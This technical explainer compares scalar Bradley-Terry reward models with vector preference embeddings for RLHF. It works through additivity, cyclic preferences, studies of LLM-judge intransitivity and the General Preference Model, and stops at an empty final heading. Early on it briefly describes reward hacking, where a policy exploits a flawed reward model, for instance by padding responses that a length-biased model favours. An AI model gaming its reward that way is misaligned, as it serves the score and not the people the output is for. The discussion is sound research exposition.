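# Whether general preference representations can replace pairwise reward models for aligning language models

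## How does a scalar reward model work, and what can it not express?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a fair summary, because an annotator who can't define a good answer can usually still say which of two answers is better. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and the method has since become a standard stage in training chat models.

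RLHF relies on a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Developers fit it to annotators' choices between responses, then train the language model being aligned to write responses with high rewards. These rewards rank all responses to a prompt from worst to best, but people's choices do not always fit a single ranking. A general preference representation instead gives each response a vector, and uses two responses' vectors to compute how strongly people prefer one to the other. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the General Preference Model, which takes this approach.

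### From choices to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the pipeline into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. Second, they sample pairs of responses to the same prompts, ask annotators to pick the better response in each pair, and fit a reward model to those choices. Third, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples of instruction-following, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

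A language model can replace the human annotator. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy but have little bias, while AI choices have little noise but more bias, and training passes that bias on systematically.

During reinforcement learning the language model goes by the name of policy. It is easiest to think of the policy as a probability distribution: for a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The usual objective is

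$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgements. Without it, an optimiser tends to find responses that score well but that people do not like, which is known as reward hacking. A familiar example is a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores because of their length, which teaches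 the policy to pad.

This objective has an exact solution, and it is worth writing down because it shows what the policy does with the rewards:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

For two responses A and B, the trained policy's odds of writing A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by $\exp((r_A-r_B)/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The sizes of the reward gaps therefore matter as well as the order of the rewards, until $\beta$ is so small that the policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) concentrate on that limit in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* because, they argue, developers typically set $\beta$ low.

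RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. For mathematics and code, developers now rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and no preference model is needed. Lambert describes RLHF as the part that deals with style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Some training recipes combine the two methods. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, went through a final stage of reinforcement learning that used both verifiable rewards and preference reward models. The choice between scalar and vector representations of preference therefore matters mostly for open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answer.

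### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that a share $P$ of annotators, shown responses A and B to the same prompt, picks A. The preference score of A over B is the log-odds of that share:

$$s(A\succ B)=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

An even split gives a score of 0, a 73% majority gives 1, an 88% majority gives 2, and a 95% majority gives 3. Swapping the two responses changes the score's sign. The score is only a convenient scale for majorities and assumes nothing about people.

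The assumption comes with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i>0$, and it wins against item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If one writes the strengths as $p_i=e^{r_i}$, the formula becomes

$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

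which in terms of preference scores is simply $s(A\succ B)=r_A-r_B$. Under Bradley-Terry, the preference score of two responses is the difference of their rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing until there is another reward to hold against it. Chess players will know the formula from the Elo rating.

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns the internal state at the last token into one number. They then minimise, over all the annotated pairs,

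$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that lost. When the two rewards are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs in the wrong order, and pairs that already stand well apart hardly move. Lambert notes that the common practice is a single pass over the data, because reward models overfit easily.

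Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once (four to nine in InstructGPT), and developers then break each ranking into all its pairs, 36 of them for nine responses. Because these pairs come from one person's ranking, they can never contradict one another. The label on each pair usually doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair with ratings of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with ratings of 2 and 3. Meta added the margin between ratings to the loss for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Without such a margin, a reward model can learn the size of a gap only from how often annotators disagree about similar pairs. A large reward difference therefore means that most annotators prefer the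 same response, not necessarily that it is much better.

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the pairs. As Zhang and colleagues note, DPO still learns an implicit reward and assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula links this reward to the choices.

### Two kinds of pairwise model

The phrase "pairwise reward model" is ambiguous because "pairwise" can describe either the model's training data or its input. A scalar reward model learns from pairs of responses but scores each one on its own.

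A pair-input preference model takes a prompt and two responses together and outputs which response is better. PairRM, an early example, joins the prompt and both responses into one long sequence, and a classifier at the end predicts the winner. For their work on summaries, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a prompt template containing a text, two summaries and an instruction to answer 1 or 2. They used the number the model assigned to one fixed token as the preference score. LLM-as-a-judge, in which a general chatbot is instructed to compare two answers and give a verdict, is also a pair-input model. Because such a model judges pairs rather than individual responses, its verdicts on A against B, B against C and C against A need not fit one order, so it can express a cycle. The verdict also need not reverse when A and B trade places in the prompt, and in practice the order of presentation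 does affect it. Each pair needs its own run, so comparing all of $K$ responses takes on the order of $K^2$ runs, while a scalar model needs $K$.

A vector representation would therefore have to replace both scalar and pair-input models. Its advocates claim that it is more expressive than a scalar model and that, compared with a pair-input model, it needs less computation and guarantees symmetry. The limits below apply only to the scalar model.

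### Scores must add

If preference scores are differences of rewards, they add up along a chain:

$$s(A\succ B)+s(B\succ C)=(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)=s(A\succ C).$$

If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, a scalar reward model fits each preference with a score difference of 1. A then scores 2 higher than C, so the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75% or 95%, the model cannot match it and also get the first two comparisons right.

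Ten responses to one prompt allow 45 pairwise comparisons. A scalar reward model has only nine free numbers to account for all 45, because it assigns ten rewards and only the differences between them matter. Nine well-chosen comparisons therefore determine the other 36, and if people's preferences really do fit the model, paying to collect those 36 would be a waste. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, and needing fewer comparisons is surely part of the reason.

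People's preferences can violate additivity without being inconsistent in any ordinary sense. A set of preferences is transitive if, whenever a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, a majority also prefers A to C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games that are transitive but for which the Elo rating fails. In these games, the first player narrowly beats both of the others, and the second beats the third by a wide margin.

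Suppose response C is a copy of B with a glaring error added, and A is a quite different kind of answer. Suppose also that 95% of people prefer B to C, but only 55% prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the preferences for B over C and A over B would have to predict that 96% prefer A to C. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at rewards of about 0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C.

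| Comparison | Share of annotators | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

In the first row, the fit gives B the highest reward even though A beats both B and C, because B beats C so often. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted order always follows total wins. Let $\gamma$ be A's share of wins against each of the others and $\delta$ be B's share against C. The fit then ranks B above A whenever $\delta>3\gamma-1$. This cannot happen if $\gamma$ is at least two-thirds, but if $\gamma$ is 60%, it happens once B beats C more than 80% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues also cite earlier work by Shah and Wainwright, who showed that some transitive preferences lie far from anything a one-dimensional model of this type can produce.

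Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is clearly right for some uses, such as best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. But the KL-penalised objective exponentiates the gaps between rewards, so stretching the scale produces a different policy. Sun and Shen also assume that a true reward underlies the choices. In the table, no set of rewards reproduces all three shares, and the fitted model preserves neither the order nor the sizes of the preferences.

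### Cycles

Worse trouble comes when the majorities run in a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such a cyclic, or intransitive, preference gives three positive scores. A scalar model needs them to sum to zero, since

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0,$$

and three positive numbers do not sum to zero. At least one comparison has to come out wrong or tied.

If the cycle is deterministic, so that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, a scalar reward can get at most two of the three comparisons right, however large the network that computes it. Three responses have six possible orders. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each get two comparisons right, and the three reverse orders each get one right. An order drawn at random therefore gets half right on average.

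Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on four cyclic datasets they had built, and measured accuracies of 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. They write in their abstract that a Bradley-Terry model behaves "like a random guess" on cyclic preferences, but that fits only the third dataset. If the test pairs fall about evenly on the three sides of each cycle, a scalar model can get at most two-thirds of them right, and on the other three datasets the models came within about five points of that ceiling. They had learned an order, which contradicts one comparison in each cycle. No amount of training would close the gap between them and a model that can represent the cycle.

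If preferences contain a cycle, changing the formula that turns rewards into probabilities does not help. Liu and colleagues use a weak definition, under which a reward model "captures" a set of preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. This requires neither a logistic curve nor additivity. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check for cycles of three. Responses A, B and C in the table above form no cycle, so a correctly ordered reward for them does exist (3, 2 and 1 would do). The Bradley-Terry loss fails to find it, but another loss might succeed.

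Where would a cycle come from, if each annotator is sensible? The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic answer in the eighteenth century, in his work on voting. Take three annotators with these rankings:

- the first prefers A to B to C
- the second prefers B to C to A
- the third prefers C to A to B

Each of the three annotators has consistent preferences, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The first and third annotators prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority.

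A developer who pools these nine votes and fits a Bradley-Terry model gets three equal rewards. In any such fit, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each response won three of its six votes, which is what equal rewards predict. The only other solutions add the same constant to all three rewards. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, while the true figure is 67%.

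This problem is hard to detect from the loss. The average loss is 0.693 per vote, and a model that predicted the true shares would reach 0.637, a gap that is easy to attribute to noisy annotators. The fit would also return three equal rewards if everybody were indifferent between the three responses, so no later stage can recover the pattern in the votes from the rewards.

Equal rewards do little harm to the policy, because the objective leaves A, B and C in the same proportions as in the reference model. Incomplete data do more damage. Suppose nobody compared A with C. The Bradley-Terry model fits the six remaining votes perfectly, with A ahead of B by 0.69 and B ahead of C by 0.69. Because these differences add, A leads C by 1.39, which implies that 80% of annotators should prefer A, although two of the three prefer C. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy's odds of A over C are about a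 million times the reference model's. If the developer had left out a different pair, the policy would have favoured a different response just as strongly.

### Several rewards in one sum

One natural reply is that responses have many qualities, and that a reward model should score them separately. Wang and colleagues built such a model, ArmoRM, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It predicts 19 separate ratings for a response, among them helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each rating, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. Most of the ratings turned out to rise with length, so the designers subtract from each a multiple of the verbosity rating, enough to remove the correlation. Then the model adds everything up:

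$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r'_i(x,y).$$

The result is still one number per response, so the limits above still apply. Whatever the weights, the score difference between responses A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, and the differences around any cycle sum to zero.

Adding a response's ratings into a single score loses cyclic preferences. Suppose three responses are rated for accuracy, tone and brevity. A has 3, 1 and 2, B has 2, 3 and 1, and C has 1, 2 and 3. A reader who prefers whichever response wins on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is Condorcet's example with criteria in place of voters. With equal weights, all three responses total 6 and tie. Any other weights put them in some order, possibly with a tie, that fails to reproduce at least one of the reader's choices.

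ArmoRM still performs well as a reward model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two responses, it scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the plain Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. ArmoRM was also trained on richer data, with ratings on many scales instead of only choices between responses, so the gain cannot be credited to the architecture alone. But the comparison shows that higher accuracy is not necessarily evidence of cycles, since ArmoRM gained more than five points without being able to represent them.

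*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing how reward models compute their scores, finds internal differences between ArmoRM and Skywork, a scalar model with a single output. In Skywork, the gap between the better and the worse response reaches half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happens earlier on average and varies far more from pair to pair. But ArmoRM's last step still reduces each response to one number, using weights that its gate computes from the prompt alone. Giving the gate the response as well would not change this. To represent the reader's circular preferences, the weights would have to depend on which two responses are being compared.

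## How common are cyclic preferences in real judgments?

Condorcet's three voters and the reader who picks whichever response wins on more criteria are hypothetical. They show that sensible rules can produce cycles, but a scalar reward model loses little if cycles hardly ever occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite a well-known 1969 psychology experiment as evidence that human judgments are intransitive.

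### Tversky's gambles

For *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky asked students to choose between two gambles at a time, from a set of five.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 (29%) | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 (33%) | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 (38%) | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 (42%) | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 (46%) | $4.00 | $1.83 |

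The students saw each gamble's payoff in print but its chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc. A difference of four percentage points is hard to see on a disc, so Tversky expected them to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, taking A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The chances of winning A and E differ by 17 points, which is easy to see, so he expected them to take E over A.

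In "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969), Amos Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who leaned towards cyclic choices, and had each of them make every choice 20 times. Most of the eight chose roughly as he had predicted. So cycles occur in people's choices, at least when an experimenter designs the options to produce them. Because of the screening, the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are among people in general.

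Tversky's criterion, known as weak stochastic transitivity, is that a person who picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each should also pick A over C at least half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that somebody can fail this test without ever having a cyclic preference. For example, one person's ranking might change from moment to moment, with equal chances of being A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, the three rankings in Condorcet's example. That person would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though every choice follows a transitive ranking.

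There is a limit to what such a person can do. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so whatever the mixture of rankings,

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2.$$

Shares of two-thirds on each link add up to 2, which is exactly the limit. Shares of 80% add up to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice in people and animals. They found that many of the data sets are consistent with choosers whose rankings are transitive but change from one choice to another.

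This defends the chooser's rationality, but it doesn't solve the problem for a scalar reward model. The model learns from the shares, and a 67% share is the same whether it comes from one annotator whose choices vary or from three whose choices never do. Whether the model can order three responses correctly therefore depends on Tversky's weaker criterion, even if psychologists have good reason to reject that criterion as a test of individual rationality.

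### Noise also produces cycles

A few observed cycles do not establish that any preference is cyclic. If three responses are equally good and annotators choose at random, a single vote on each pair has eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look cyclic. The rate falls slowly as the responses move apart in quality. The table below assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the three responses have equal reward gaps between neighbours.

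| Reward gap between neighbours | Votes for the better neighbour | Votes for the best over the worst | Triples that look cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

If a dataset has one vote per pair and a cycle rate of 13%, a scalar reward model may still describe it perfectly.

Telling a real cycle from a chance one requires collecting the same comparisons many times, varying which response comes first, and checking whether all three majorities hold up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, chance cycles run in both directions equally often, so a consistent direction is another sign of a real cycle. The test needs many votes. If the true share of votes favoring one response in a pair is 60%, it takes about 150 votes to have an 80% chance of showing that the share exceeds one half (at the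 usual 5% level). A cycle has three such pairs, and all of them must pass, so 450 votes on three responses to one prompt would confirm a real cycle only about half the time.

### What preference data can show

Human preference datasets for language models are poorly suited to measuring how often preferences are cyclic, even when they are large. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. At least 95% of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has the higher score. These preferences are transitive by construction, because three comments cannot each have a higher score than the next in a cycle. A smaller part comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on two models' answers to their own prompt, and there is usually no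 third answer that could complete a cycle. Annotators who rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, cannot express a cycle either. A low rate of cycles in such data is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are rarely cyclic.

Language models that act as judges are easier to study, because researchers can run every comparison. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge answers to the 805 open-ended instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge compared the answers of three chat models at a time, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. The researchers averaged the probabilities the judge assigned and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

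When ties are allowed, preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. For example, Xu and colleagues count a violation when a judge prefers A to B but considers each tied with C. They also report violation rates without the tie band, and nearly all the remaining violations are full cycles.

| Quality of the three chat models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, full cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, full cycles |
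|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Full cycles are rare for both judges. They are most common when the three models are close in quality, and the judge's preference matters least in those cases.

Position bias accounts for many of the violations. If the order were random, a judge that always picked the answer shown first would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, the same share as coin flips. Averaging over both orders turns such verdicts into ties. This is roughly what happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Position affected its verdicts on more than 96% of the instructions, its averages clustered near 50%, and its violations almost disappear without the tie band. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging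 over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer violations than showing each pair in one random order.

In the comparison of three close models, GPT-4-Turbo gave consistent verdicts on all three pairs for 217 of the 805 instructions when the order of the answers changed. Only one of those 217 produced a full cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Position bias may not explain the whole difference, because a judge is also more likely to stick to its verdict when one answer is clearly better, and clear differences rarely produce cycles. More consistency across orders also doesn't always mean fewer cycles. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason step by step before each verdict, the number of instructions with consistent verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number of full cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. They suspect that the judge weighs several criteria and that close answers lead to cyclic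 preferences.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found similarly low rates when they had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, the share of cyclic triples ranged from 0.8% with Llama-3.1-70B to 4.1% with Mistral-Small-3.1. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so many documents had at least one cycle despite the low rates. Between a third and a half did for coherence, and up to two-thirds did for fluency. On one document, 30% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic, more than expected by chance.

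Gupta and Kumar also removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, then checked whether the resulting ranking of the summaries agreed better with human ratings. Agreement improved for one judge, worsened for another, and stayed the same for the other two. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise. But the human ratings are averages on a five-point scale, which always form a ranking, so the comparison could not have revealed a cycle in human preferences.

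Researchers disagree about whether better judges produce fewer cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that intransitivity is common and worse in weaker judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues (not the ArmoRM team), who traced 85% to 90% of violations to ties and found that violations did not fall steadily as judges became more capable. Figures from Xu and colleagues suggest that the answer depends largely on whether ties are counted. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far worse than GPT-4-Turbo when they are, but about the same when they are excluded.

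### Inconsistency that is not noise

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, come closest to the repeated test described above. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items, in both orders and with four different wordings, and sampled each comparison repeatedly. Then they tested a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If most choices favour A over B and B over C, the share for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of those two shares:

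$$P(A\succ C)\ \ge\ \max\{P(A\succ B),\,P(B\succ C)\}.$$

Any model that gives each item a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score meets this condition, whatever that distribution is. Chawla and colleagues compared the violations they saw with those that sampling error would produce under any such model. They rejected a single noisy ranking as the explanation in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the result held when they fixed the wording and the order of presentation.

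This is better evidence against scalar scores than a count of cycles, but it doesn't measure how often cycles occur. Preferences can fail the condition without forming a cycle, as in the earlier example of a response, its copy with a glaring error, and a quite different answer. Some of the violations Chawla and colleagues found are cycles, however. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

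The items were not model responses either, but jokes, moral dilemmas, American cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. The models violated the condition even for the cities, whose populations have a true order. A judge's inconsistencies can therefore be systematic without expressing any preference that a reward model ought to reproduce. A more expressive model trained on AI judgments might learn the judge's mistakes more faithfully than a scalar model would.

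### Do cycles become certain with enough responses?

Liu and colleagues approach the question from theory and calculate how often majorities should form a cycle. They assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses to a prompt, and that the annotators, at least three of them, draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that social choice theorists call impartial culture. Then

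$$P(\text{at least one cycle})\ \ge\ 1-c_1e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

A small calculation shows why the probability rises so fast. Three annotators can rank three responses in $6^3=216$ ways. A majority cycle occurs only if each annotator holds a different one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, or a different one of their reversals. That happens in 12 of the 216 cases, or 5.6%. We can divide 120 responses into 40 separate groups of three. Random rankings order each group independently, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{40}$, about 10%. The chance of at least one cycle among the 120 responses is therefore about 90%, or higher once we count cycles that cross groups.

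The result concerns whether at least one cycle exists. In the same calculation, the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 5.6% however many responses there are. A cycle can therefore be almost certain to exist somewhere even when more than 94% of triples have none. Similarly, Gupta and Kumar found cycles in many documents but in few triples.

Impartial culture assumes that annotators share no tendency to prefer one response over another, even a correct answer over gibberish. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to what they call the Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator ranks responses from the top down, picking each from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight, so good responses, which have larger weights, tend to rank higher. The bound keeps its form as long as all weights lie between two fixed limits, but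 its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

The extension weakens the case against scalar rewards more than it strengthens it. Under the Luce model, a random annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Across the whole population, majorities follow the weights and cannot form a cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel will, by chance, sometimes outvote the population's true majority. A reward model trained on the choices of many different annotators would average these accidents away, and a scalar reward would then fit perfectly.

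Liu and colleagues also estimated how often cycles occur without relying on small panels. They simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a majority cycle. The simulation treats every division as equally likely, but real annotators tend to agree about bad answers, so the true rate could well be lower. It would be higher for prompts that split people into camps. Liu and colleagues also cite a case from real data, a majority cycle in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001.

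### A dataset of constructed cycles

To test their model, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a collection of model responses that GPT-4 rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for prompts with at least three rated responses and checked whether the ratings could form a cycle if the criterion changed from one comparison to the next. In their worked example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Honesty alone gives the order C, A, B, so two ordinary rankings that disagree about one pair, here B and C, can produce a cycle when they are combined this way.

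The researchers obtained four datasets of 216 to 363 instances by leaving out one of the four criteria at a time. These datasets can test whether a model can fit a cycle. They don't show that anybody has cyclic preferences, because no evaluator made the three choices as overall judgments. They also don't show how common cycles are, because the researchers searched for suitable triples and picked the criterion for each link. If the prompt named the criterion, a scalar reward model could in principle get every comparison right, because each criterion has its own ranking.

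In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues present two more UltraFeedback examples as cycles that occur "even without changing the criteria". The first prompt asks for the history and significance of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. Response A confuses the centre with other institutions, B makes serious factual errors about it, and C gives a thorough history of an art museum that it mistakes for the centre. The second prompt asks for details of a school cooking competition. A invents a three-stage format, B is lively but speculative, and C stays closest to the prompt. In both cases, the claimed cycle is A over B, B over C, and C over A.

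| Prompt | Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts centre | A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| | B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| | C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cooking | A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| | B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| | C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Neither set of ratings produces a cycle if the better response is the one that wins on more criteria. For the arts centre, C beats B on three of the four criteria and beats A by two to one, with a tie on truthfulness. For the cooking competition, B beats A on three of the four criteria, but the claimed cycle needs A to beat B. C also beats A, and B and C tie. Adding up the ratings gives the same winners.

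Zhang and colleagues argue for the cycles in words instead. For the arts centre, they say that A beats B because it is more accurate, that "some evaluators" prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that "others" prefer C to A because C is more thorough. The reason and the supposed evaluators both change with each comparison, much as the criterion did in the constructed datasets. Different people can produce a majority cycle, but the same group would have to vote on all three pairs to establish one, and Zhang and colleagues report no such votes.

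## How does a preference embedding represent a cycle?

A scalar reward places every response on a line, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. On a clock face, however, 4 comes after 12, 8 comes after 4, and 12 comes after 8, if "after" means less than half a turn clockwise. The General Preference Model compares responses this way. It gives each response a direction in one or more planes, and the angle between two directions determines which response wins and by how much.

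### From text to score

Like a scalar reward model, the General Preference Model is a language model with a small addition. It reads a prompt and a response as one text, and its last layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A scalar reward model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one list of weights to get the reward. The General Preference Model uses $2k$ lists of weights, called the embedding head, to get $2k$ numbers. It then divides them all by the same number so that their squares add up to 1, which gives a unit vector called the preference embedding. Zhang and colleagues trained models whose embeddings had 2, 4, 6 and 8 coordinates.

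The coordinates come in pairs, and each pair is a point in a plane of its own. Write $(p_{il},q_{il})$ for the point of response $i$ in plane $l$. To compare $i$ with $j$, the model rotates $j$'s point by a quarter turn and takes the inner product with $i$'s point. The matrix for a quarter turn is

$$\mathbf{R}_l=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

so the comparison in plane $l$ comes to

$$u_l(i,j)=q_{il}\,p_{jl}-p_{il}\,q_{jl}.$$

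Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes the sign of the score, so a response compared with itself scores zero. This property, called skew-symmetry, rules out position bias.

The full operator has $k$ of these blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it acts on each plane separately. The operator stays fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that any skew-symmetric operator that preserves vector length is the same operator in rotated coordinates, and the embedding head can learn the rotation.

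The last component is a gate that weights the planes. A second linear layer reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs one weight $\lambda_l(x)$ for each plane. A language model reads from left to right, so this hidden state can't depend on the response, and both responses get the same weights. The paper only requires the weights to be non-negative. The code published with *GPM Gemma 2B*, one of the trained models, passes them through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. The weighted sum is the raw score:

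$$u(i\succ j\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,u_l(i,j).$$

The preference embedding's gate weights comparisons between responses, whereas ArmoRM's weights ratings of single responses. A single plane of comparisons is enough to represent a cycle. Zhang and colleagues hope that the planes will correspond to qualities such as helpfulness or style, but the embedding can represent a cycle whether or not they do. With six coordinates on Gemma-2B, whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the embedding head and gate together add about 18,000 weights to a model of 2.5 billion.

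Zhang and colleagues use two sign conventions for the score. They define it as $\langle\mathbf{R}\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j\rangle$, and their published code follows this definition, but their implementation formula and theorems use $\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}\mathbf{v}_j$, which has the opposite sign. The choice doesn't affect what the model can learn, because exchanging the two coordinates in every plane converts one into the other. The formulas here follow the second convention, as does *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model as a reward.

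### Three responses on a circle

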